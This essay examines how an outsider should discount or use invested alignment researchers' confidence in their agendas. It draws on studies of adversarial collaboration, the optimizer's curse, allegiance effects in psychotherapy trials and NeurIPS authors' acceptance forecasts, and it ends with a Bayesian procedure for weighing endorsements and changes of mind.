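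By Dorling's formula, a failed prediction can divide the odds of the proponents' core hypothesis by at most 1.4 if they give the auxiliary assumption a probability of only 0.3, but by as much as 10 if they give it 0.9. Readers cannot tell these cases apart if the proponents register the prediction without their confidence in the auxiliary assumption. An alignment contest between, say, interpretability tools and debate would face the same problem, because a task that suits one approach may test the other only through assumptions that the other's supporters barely believe.

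Scientists who have taken part in adversarial collaborations give mixed accounts of their effect. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* (Isch, Tetlock and Clark, 2025) reports the experiences of 29 scholars from 13 such projects. About 34 percent said that views had shifted, 24 percent said they had not, and 41 percent gave a more complicated answer. One said that people rarely change their minds much and "just open them a little wider". Another reported that a decision in their own team's analysis had partly caused a drastic conflict with an existing model. This scholar changed their mind about an auxiliary assumption, which may be a more realistic aim for one experiment than changing someone's mind about the core of a theory.

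These figures probably make the method look better than it is, because nobody who had abandoned a collaboration replied. Philip Tetlock, one of the three who ran the survey, has long promoted adversarial collaboration and also worked on both FRI studies.

### When people did change their minds

Researchers have changed their views more when they analysed data on the claim itself. In one project, many research teams separately analysed the same data on whether religious people report greater well-being. *Subjective evidence evaluation survey for many-analysts studies* found that afterwards 45 percent of the teams considered the hypothesis more likely, 10 percent considered it less likely, and 45 percent had not changed their view. The share that thought it likely rose from 74 to 95 percent. Most teams already thought so at the start, so the doubters were joining a majority, which is easier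 than two opposed camps reaching agreement.

Repeated tests of one claim also change people's beliefs. *How do psychology researchers interpret the results of multiple replication studies?* gave researchers the results of four replications of an experiment. The more replications were statistically significant, the more the researchers believed the underlying theory. Replications have an advantage over most tests of an alignment agenda because people largely know beforehand what success or failure would mean.

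Who reports contrary evidence also matters. In *Editorial Decisions May Perpetuate Belief in Invalid Research Findings*, participants reported how far they would still believe a finding after such evidence appeared.

| Where the contrary evidence appeared | Original authors did not acknowledge it | Original authors acknowledged it |
|---|---|---|
| In a different journal | 58.6 | 20.8 |
| In the journal that published the finding | 41.3 | 13.9 |

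The participants responded to imagined cases, but their answers are sensible. Authors usually have reasons to defend their work, so when they admit it was wrong, the evidence against it is probably good. The 2020 report on obfuscated arguments deserves extra weight for the same reason.

None of these studies asked alignment researchers how confident they were in a particular agenda. To measure whether a failed test changes their confidence, researchers would have to survey the same people about the same narrowly worded core claim before and after the test, including those who leave the agenda. Suppose five researchers on an agenda give its core claim a probability of 0.8 and another five give it 0.4, for an average of 0.6. A test fails, and all ten lower their estimates by 0.1. If the five less confident researchers then move to other work, the average among those still on the agenda rises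 to 0.7, even though every one of them lost confidence.

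## What an invested researcher's confidence tells an outsider

People who work on an alignment agenda usually rate its chances higher than outsiders do. They may know more, because they have run experiments that nobody published and have seen which problems turned out to be easy. They may have chosen the work because they already believed in it. Or their past effort, reputation and salary may have biased their judgement.

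An outsider has to separate these reasons because they don't all justify the same discount on an insider's confidence. Suppose she gives an agenda's core claim a probability of 50 percent and an insider gives it 90. If the whole gap comes from evidence he has seen and she has not, she should move to 90. If it comes entirely from who joins the agenda, or from what he has invested in it, she should stay at 50. If she thinks there is a one in three chance that the gap comes from his evidence, she should move to about 63.

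### People join the agendas that look best to them

Selection makes insiders too optimistic even if nobody is biased. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer’s Curse*, showed that people who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to disappoint them. In their example, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate is 0.85 on average, which is the expected disappointment. With thirty options it is about 2, according to *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It*.

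Their remedy is to treat each estimate as noisy and combine it with a prior. Let an agenda's promise be measured from the average agenda, so that zero means average. If true promise and errors of judgement are independent and both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, then:

expected true promise = apparent promise × variance of true promise / (variance of true promise + variance of errors)

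If true promise and the errors in judging it have equal variance, the fraction is one half, so an apparent promise of 2 implies an expected true promise of 1. If the errors have four times the variance of true promise, the expected value is only 0.4, and if they have a quarter of the variance, it is 1.6. Judgements of alignment agendas probably contain large errors, because there have been few decisive tests, so an outsider should shrink those judgements a good deal.

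Shrinking can also change which agenda looks best. An agenda with an apparent promise of 2 and equal variances has an expected promise of 1. Another with an apparent promise of 1.5, but a quarter of the error variance, has an expected promise of 1.2. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box had a nearly exact label of 50, and the other nine had very noisy labels, the highest of which was 60. Those nine boxes each held 45 coins.

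Other commenters objected that it is not obvious which prior to use. Statisticians often answer this with a hierarchical model, which estimates the spread of true values from many options at once. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a statistician's blog post, notes that Smith and Winkler used this kind of analysis. The method works less well for alignment because few agendas have run long enough for anyone to compare their early promise with what they achieved. If an insider has already corrected his estimate for noise, an outsider who then halves it will make it too low.

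The same effect occurs when many people judge a single agenda. Suppose 1,000 researchers each form an unbiased estimate of its promise, with independent errors of standard deviation 1, and everyone whose estimate is above 1 joins.

| True promise of the agenda | Researchers who join | Average estimate among those who join |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 159 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 500 | 1.8 |

The insiders are almost equally enthusiastic in both cases, but three times as many people join the better agenda. An outsider would therefore learn more from how many qualified people examined the agenda and declined to join than from how excited its members are. That number is hard to find, because people who decline rarely write about their decision.

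Hiring can select for belief a second time. *Beetles, Biased Promotions, and Persistence of False Belief* models a science in which tenured researchers favour candidates who share their beliefs, and finds that the field may never converge on the true paradigm. A field is at risk when its tenure process is unlikely to turn away someone who holds a false view. Young alignment agendas may be at risk, since they have few results that could show a candidate's view to be false.

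Selection affects the evidence insiders cite as well as their opinions. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) explains that people who look only at statistically significant results overestimate the size of effects, especially when studies have little power to detect them. If an agenda's members mostly mention its most impressive experiments, an outsider should expect later ones to be less impressive.

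### Beliefs owed to where people trained

A researcher may also hold a belief because of where he happened to study. The philosopher G. A. Cohen described his own case in *If You're an Egalitarian, How Come You're So Rich?* (2000). He chose Oxford over Harvard for his graduate work, and there he came to accept the distinction between analytic truths, which hold because of what words mean, and synthetic truths, which depend on how the world is. Students at Harvard, where W. V. Quine had attacked the distinction, tended to reject it. Cohen believed he would probably have rejected it too if he had gone to Harvard, and he could not regard studying at Oxford as a reason to think the distinction sound.

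An interpretability researcher who joined the field because a nearby laboratory had a vacancy could tell a story like Cohen's. Roger White, in *You Just Believe That Because…* (2010), doubts that the origin of a belief is by itself a reason to give up much confidence in it. Cohen's story is troubling partly because it reminds him that equally able people considered the same arguments and disagreed, which he could have known without thinking about his own education. The history of a belief should also worry someone if it shows that he formed it in an unreliable way. If it reveals neither such disagreement nor unreliability, he can go back to the arguments and judge them again.

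The economist Robin Hanson takes a stricter view in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes* (2006). He considers two astronomers who have the same data but disagree about whether the universe is finite, and who attribute their disagreement to different priors. He shows that neither can consistently believe that, whatever the size of the universe, nature was just as likely to have given them each other's priors. To keep her prior, an astronomer has to think that it has some connection with the truth that her colleague's lacks.

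Ten years of seeing which ideas about neural networks survive might have some connection to whether interpretability will work, whereas a vacancy at a nearby laboratory has none. The interpretability researcher could therefore defend an optimistic prior by arguing that experience trained his intuition, but he would need a reason to think that it trained him better than a critic's experience trained the critic. Hanson's condition applies to the critic too, who may have learned to distrust interpretability from a supervisor who disliked it.

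White and Hanson focus mainly on what the believer should do. An outsider who has not yet judged the arguments has more reason to care where the researcher's belief came from, because she is using it as evidence. If his training would have produced the belief whether or not the core is true, his belief gives her no evidence about the core.

### How far allegiance shifts the results of trials

Nobody seems to have measured how much investment biases alignment researchers' judgement. Psychotherapy offers a partial comparison, because the people who test a therapy have often invented it or taught it. Researchers call a preference for one therapy "allegiance".

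Early estimates of the effect of researcher allegiance were much larger than the average in later work. Leichsenring, Abbass and colleagues (2016) cite a 1999 study by Lester Luborsky and colleagues in which allegiance accounted for 69 percent of the variation in outcomes. Munder, Brütsch and colleagues (2013), in *Researcher allegiance in psychotherapy outcome research*, combined thirty meta-analyses and found an average correlation of 0.26 between allegiance and outcome, or about 7 percent of the variation.

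In *A systematic appraisal of allegiance effect in randomized controlled trials of psychotherapy*, Dragioti, Dimoliatis and colleagues (2015) compared trials with and without an invested author, using 240 randomised trials from thirty meta-analyses. The odds ratio in favour of the therapy was 1.31 times as large when an author had an allegiance to it (95 percent confidence interval 1.03 to 1.66). Suppose 40 percent of untreated patients recover, and independent trials find that a therapy doubles the odds of recovery. The reported recovery rate among treated patients would be 57 percent in those trials and about 64 percent in trials by invested researchers.

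| Trials compared | Odds ratio with an invested author, relative to trials without one |
|---|---|
| All | 1.31 |
| Author developed the therapy and supervised or trained the therapists | 2.39 |
| Nobody checked that therapists delivered the therapy as intended | 1.54 |
| Somebody checked | 0.99 |

The figure of 2.39 comes from only six meta-analyses and is very uncertain. For cognitive behavioural therapy, the most studied type, Dragioti and colleagues found no significant effect of having an invested author. In 12 of the 30 meta-analyses, the trials without an invested author gave more favourable results.

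These figures alone do not show that allegiance causes bias, because researchers may prefer a therapy that earlier trials showed to work, or may deliver their preferred therapy more skilfully. Munder, Flückiger and colleagues (2012), in *Is the allegiance effect an epiphenomenon of true efficacy differences between treatments?*, tested the first explanation by looking only at comparisons between equally effective treatments for post-traumatic stress disorder. Allegiance still accounted for 12 percent of the variation, though it should have predicted nothing if it merely reflected which treatment was better. *The neglect of treatment-construct validity in psychotherapy research* describes another analysis of 79 comparisons, in which allegiance was more strongly associated with outcomes when the methods were poor. A team that favours one treatment may, for example, put less effort into the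 other.

The most recent evidence is weaker. Schünemann, Jansen and colleagues (2025), in *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy?*, examined fifty studies comparing humanistic therapies with other kinds. They expected allegiance to the other therapies to make the humanistic ones look worse, but it significantly affected only two of the five outcomes they tested.

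The 1.31 figure describes patients' recovery, not confidence in a theory, so an outsider shouldn't simply divide an alignment researcher's odds by it. She can learn more from the conditions under which the effect grows or disappears. She should worry most about experiments in which an agenda's inventors also built the comparison method and nobody outside the team checked it. An example in interpretability would be an experiment in which a new tool beats a simple probe that the tool's inventors spent only an afternoon on.

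### How authors rate their own papers

Machine learning researchers have also made checkable forecasts about their own work. In 2021 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading conference in the field, asked authors to estimate the chance that each of their submissions would be accepted. The organisers reminded them that the conference had accepted about 21 percent of papers over the previous four years. *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions* (Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues, 2022) reports a median forecast of 70 percent. The conference accepted 25.8 percent of submissions.

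Authors' forecasts of acceptance were fairly accurate up to 35 percent, so an outsider who divided every forecast by three would make the low ones less accurate. Above 35 percent, forecasts had no correlation with acceptance. Papers whose authors said 90 percent did no better on average than papers whose authors said 50 percent. More than 5 percent of the forecasts were 100 percent.

Experience with the review process did not make authors' forecasts much more accurate. Rastogi and colleagues scored each forecast by its squared error, so lower scores are better. Forecasting 25 percent for every paper would have scored about 0.19. Authors invited to oversee reviews scored 0.33, and those invited only to review scored 0.36, a difference that was not statistically significant.

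Authors were better at comparing their own papers. When the conference accepted one of an author's papers and rejected another, the author had ranked the accepted one higher 66 percent of the time. Co-authors who ranked the same two papers agreed only slightly more often, 68 percent of the time. An outsider could therefore ask an insider which parts of his agenda are most and least promising, instead of how promising it is overall.

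The survey is probably some evidence about alignment researchers, many of whom publish at such conferences. But authors answered for only about 27 percent of the author–paper pairs, and some may have exaggerated in case reviewers saw their answers. Peer review is a noisy measure of quality. In a separate experiment that year, two committees reached different decisions on 23 percent of the papers that both reviewed. This noise doesn't justify the high forecasts, because the survey asked about acceptance, not quality. Authors also learn within months whether a paper was accepted, while someone who forecasts the success of an alignment agenda may wait decades to learn whether they were too confident.

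### When a biased adviser is worth hearing

Calvert (1985), in *The value of biased information*, found that a rational decision maker who relies on imperfect advisers can sometimes do better by choosing a biased one. Myers (1998), in *When biased advice is a good thing*, explains that this is because a recommendation against an adviser's known bias is a warning that a neutral adviser could not give.

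Suppose an insider endorses their agenda with probability 0.95 if its core is true and 0.80 if it is false. An outsider who starts out 50 percent confident in the core should rise only to 54 percent after an endorsement, because the insider would probably have endorsed the agenda even if its core were false. If the insider abandons the agenda, the Bayes factor is 0.05/0.20, or one quarter, and the outsider should fall to 20 percent. The table compares this insider with a neutral reviewer and a researcher on a rival agenda. All the figures are invented.

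| Adviser | Chance of endorsing if the core is true | Chance of endorsing if it is false | Outsider after an endorsement | Outsider after a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insider | 0.95 | 0.80 | 54% | 20% |
| Neutral reviewer | 0.70 | 0.30 | 70% | 30% |
| Rival | 0.20 | 0.05 | 80% | 46% |

Which adviser is most useful depends on what the outsider would do without advice. A funder who will support the agenda at any probability above 25 percent would fund it whatever the neutral reviewer said. Only the insider could change her mind, by giving up on the agenda. If she instead required 75 percent, only the rival could change her mind. This is one way it can be rational, as Calvert argued, to seek out advisers who lean towards what one already plans to do.

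Choosing like-minded advisers has a drawback for the community. Wing Suen (2004) points out in *The Self-Perpetuation of Biased Beliefs* that people who do this will mostly hear advice that reinforces their existing views, which can polarise opinion. With the figures above, the first funder hears an endorsement seven times out of eight and rises to 54 percent, while the second hears a rejection just as often and falls to 46 percent.

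These calculations also assume that the outsider knows how biased each adviser is. Suppose she thinks an insider is equally likely to be frank or a promoter. A frank insider gives a good report on each new experiment with a probability of 0.9 if the core is true and 0.1 if it is false, while a promoter always gives one. One good report raises her confidence that the core is true from 50 to 63 percent. After ten good reports in a row, her confidence is only 57 percent, because a frank insider would probably have reported a disappointment by then even if the core were true. Richard Suen shows in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation* (2025) that disagreement about bias, like doubt about a test's reliability, can keep people divided however much they hear.

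Insiders may also change what they say if they expect people to discount it. If a grant-maker halves every applicant's estimate, an honest applicant has a reason to double his. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who chooses between an adviser who shares her aims and a better-informed one who is more biased. The leader sometimes does best to exclude the adviser she agrees with, because that keeps the better-informed one truthful. A simpler option for a funder is to base the grant on the quality of the research plan rather than on the applicant's reported probability of success.

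### Why a change of mind is worth more than a level of confidence

An insider's stated confidence mixes his evidence with his prior, and his prior may reflect selection, training or investment. The change in his confidence after a new result depends much less on the prior. To recover the Bayes factor he applied, an outsider can divide his new odds by his old ones:

Bayes factor = insider's odds afterwards / insider's odds before

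If an invested researcher's confidence in an agenda falls from 95 to 80 percent, his odds fall from 19 to 4, so the Bayes factor is 4/19, or about 0.21. An outsider who was at 50 percent and accepts his reading of the evidence should fall to 17 percent. This can feel wrong, because he is still far more confident than she was. If she looked only at his current confidence, she might even raise her estimate after hearing that his confidence has fallen.

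The method also removes the effect of a constant exaggeration. If the insider always states odds three times as high as his real ones, his real confidence fell from 86 to 57 percent, and the ratio of his later odds to his earlier odds is still 4/19.

It works badly if his earlier figure was loose, especially near the top of the scale.

| Insider's real confidence before | Insider's confidence afterwards | Outsider who started at 50 percent |
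|---|---|---|
| 99% | 80% | 4% |
| 95% | 80% | 17% |
| 90% | 80% | 31% |

People often say "95 percent" when they mean only that they are very confident, so an outsider should treat a researcher's stated figure as a range. If he has changed his mind, she should also find out why. If he took a failed test as strong evidence because he trusted the test cases, and she had always doubted them, she should not adopt his Bayes factor. If he changed his mind because he now expects dangerous AI sooner, and she already expected that, she learns nothing new from his change.

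An insider who does not change his mind is harder to interpret. National Affairs' *Bias Training* quotes a summary of laboratory experiments in which experts were more likely than novices to double down after unfavorable feedback and to make overly precise predictions. The experimenters attributed this to the feedback threatening people's identity as experts. So if an invested researcher is as confident after a failed test as before, the test may still have been informative. An outsider would do better to look at the result herself or ask somebody with less at stake.

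### What outsiders could take from one reversal

Google DeepMind's decision to give sparse autoencoders (SAEs) lower priority is a good case for this method, because the team said what it had believed and what changed its mind. Smith and colleagues wrote that they no longer expected SAEs to be a "magic bullet" for interpretability. They gave no probabilities, so an outsider has to guess them.

Suppose an outsider guesses that the team's confidence that SAEs would transform interpretability fell from 60 to 20 percent. The team's odds then fell from 1.5 to 0.25, a Bayes factor of one sixth. If she was at 50 percent and knew nothing about the evidence, she should fall to 14 percent.

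But other groups' published failures had also influenced the team. If she had already divided her odds by three after reading those studies, she would apply only the remaining factor of one half, going from her current 50 percent to 33 percent. Applying the full factor of one sixth would count the published failures twice.

An outsider also has to keep the lowered claim separate from broader ones. Smith and colleagues said they were not committing to giving up on SAEs and might return to them if someone made progress on the main problems. They also said it is extremely hard to tell fundamental faults from fixable ones.

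The researchers who changed direction are now invested in the new one. In December 2025 the Google DeepMind team called on other researchers to join its pragmatic approach, saying it had already proved more promising than trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. An outsider should treat that endorsement much like an earlier endorsement of SAEs from the same people. Their statement that their own progress had disappointed them deserves more weight, because they had reasons not to make it.

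### Choosing between experts

Outsiders who can't follow the technical arguments have to decide whom to believe. In *Experts* (2001), Alvin Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice can use when two experts disagree: how well each argues and answers the other, how many other experts agree with each, what credentials they have, what interests might bias them, and how often they have been right before.

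Goldman warns against simply counting heads. If a second person would endorse whatever the first one says, whether or not it is true, his agreement adds nothing. The outsider needs this ratio:

P(second person agrees | first person endorses, and the core is true) / P(second person agrees | first person endorses, and the core is false)

A devoted follower would endorse the agenda with probability 1 whether its core is true or false, so the likelihood ratio is 1, and even fifty such endorsements leave the odds unchanged. If a colleague would endorse it with probability 0.8 if the core is true and 0.4 if it is false, that colleague's endorsement doubles the odds. So one endorsement from someone with a record of disagreeing with the founder can outweigh endorsements from all the founder's students.

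Goldman thinks that track records may be the novice's best evidence. A novice cannot assess an astronomer's calculation of the next eclipse, but she can see whether the eclipse happens. No one has yet tested an alignment agenda on the systems it is meant for, so its supporters have no track record on the core claim. They could still build one on smaller questions by predicting the results of their next ten experiments. Correct predictions would show that they understand present models, which is some reason to listen to them about later ones.

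### Critics and former insiders

The corrections so far could leave an outsider trusting only people who have never worked on the agenda and may know very little about it. Suppose an insider has seen three unpublished successes, each of which would double anyone's odds in the agenda's favor. An outsider who starts at 50 percent and dismisses his confidence as bias stays there, although the evidence would have taken her to 89 percent. She can avoid much of this error by asking to see the experiments. If he shows her, she can judge them herself instead of deciding how much to trust his enthusiasm.

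An insider may have knowledge that is hard to pass on to an outsider, such as a feel for which failures are easy to fix. In Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, the advisor with the longest experience of these questions was among the more optimistic. That optimism could have come from knowledge gained through experience, or from selection, since optimistic people may be more likely to keep working on these questions. We can't tell which from a single review.

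Critics are invested too. Researchers on rival agendas compete for the same grants, and someone who has spent years attacking an idea would find it embarrassing to concede. The same is true of people who study bias. In their review of psychotherapy research, Munder and colleagues found that the measured effect of researchers' allegiance varied with how committed the meta-analysts were to the idea that allegiance causes bias.

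People who leave an agenda are a selected group too. Even when an agenda is sound, some members will reassess it and, by chance, judge it too harshly, and they are the most likely to leave. Former members may also need to justify leaving to a new employer or to themselves. Those who publish their reasons probably differ from those who leave quietly for a better salary.

An outsider should therefore ask how many people stayed. In the earlier example, an insider abandons the agenda with a probability of 0.05 if its core is true and 0.20 if it is false. Suppose a team has ten members who decide independently. If the outsider hears that one has left and ignores the rest, her confidence in the core falls from 50 to 20 percent. If she also counts the nine who stayed, each of whose decisions is slight evidence for the core, she ends at 54 percent. If two of the ten had left, she would end at 20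 percent. If the nine stayed because they trust the team's leader, their decisions together would be little more evidence than one person's.

When researchers admit a problem with an agenda they still work on, as in the report on obfuscated arguments in debate, their admission is stronger evidence than a resignation, because they don't have to justify leaving.

### A procedure for an outsider

An outsider could go through these steps for any agenda, and for its critics as well.

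1. Write down the core claim in one sentence and give it a probability before asking any insider.
2. Ask insiders for evidence that is not public, and judge it directly.
3. Find out how many qualified people looked at the agenda and declined to join, and how many members have left.
4. For each endorsement or criticism, estimate how likely that person was to make it if the core is true and if it is false. Count people who follow each other's lead as one.
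5. Ask insiders how confident they were a year ago and what changed their minds. Turn the change into a Bayes factor, after removing any evidence already counted.
6. Repeat the calculation with less favourable guesses and keep the range.

Suppose an outsider starts out 30 percent confident in the agenda's core. An insider shows her an unpublished replication that she considers 2 to 1 evidence for the core, which raises her confidence to 46 percent. Five of his colleagues then endorse the agenda, but they all work for him, so she counts them as one insider and moves to 50 percent. Another researcher tells her that a failed test, which she had not heard about, lowered his confidence from 90 to 75 percent. His odds fell from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1, so she divides hers by three and ends at 25 percent. If he said 90 loosely and meant 85, she ends at 35 percent.
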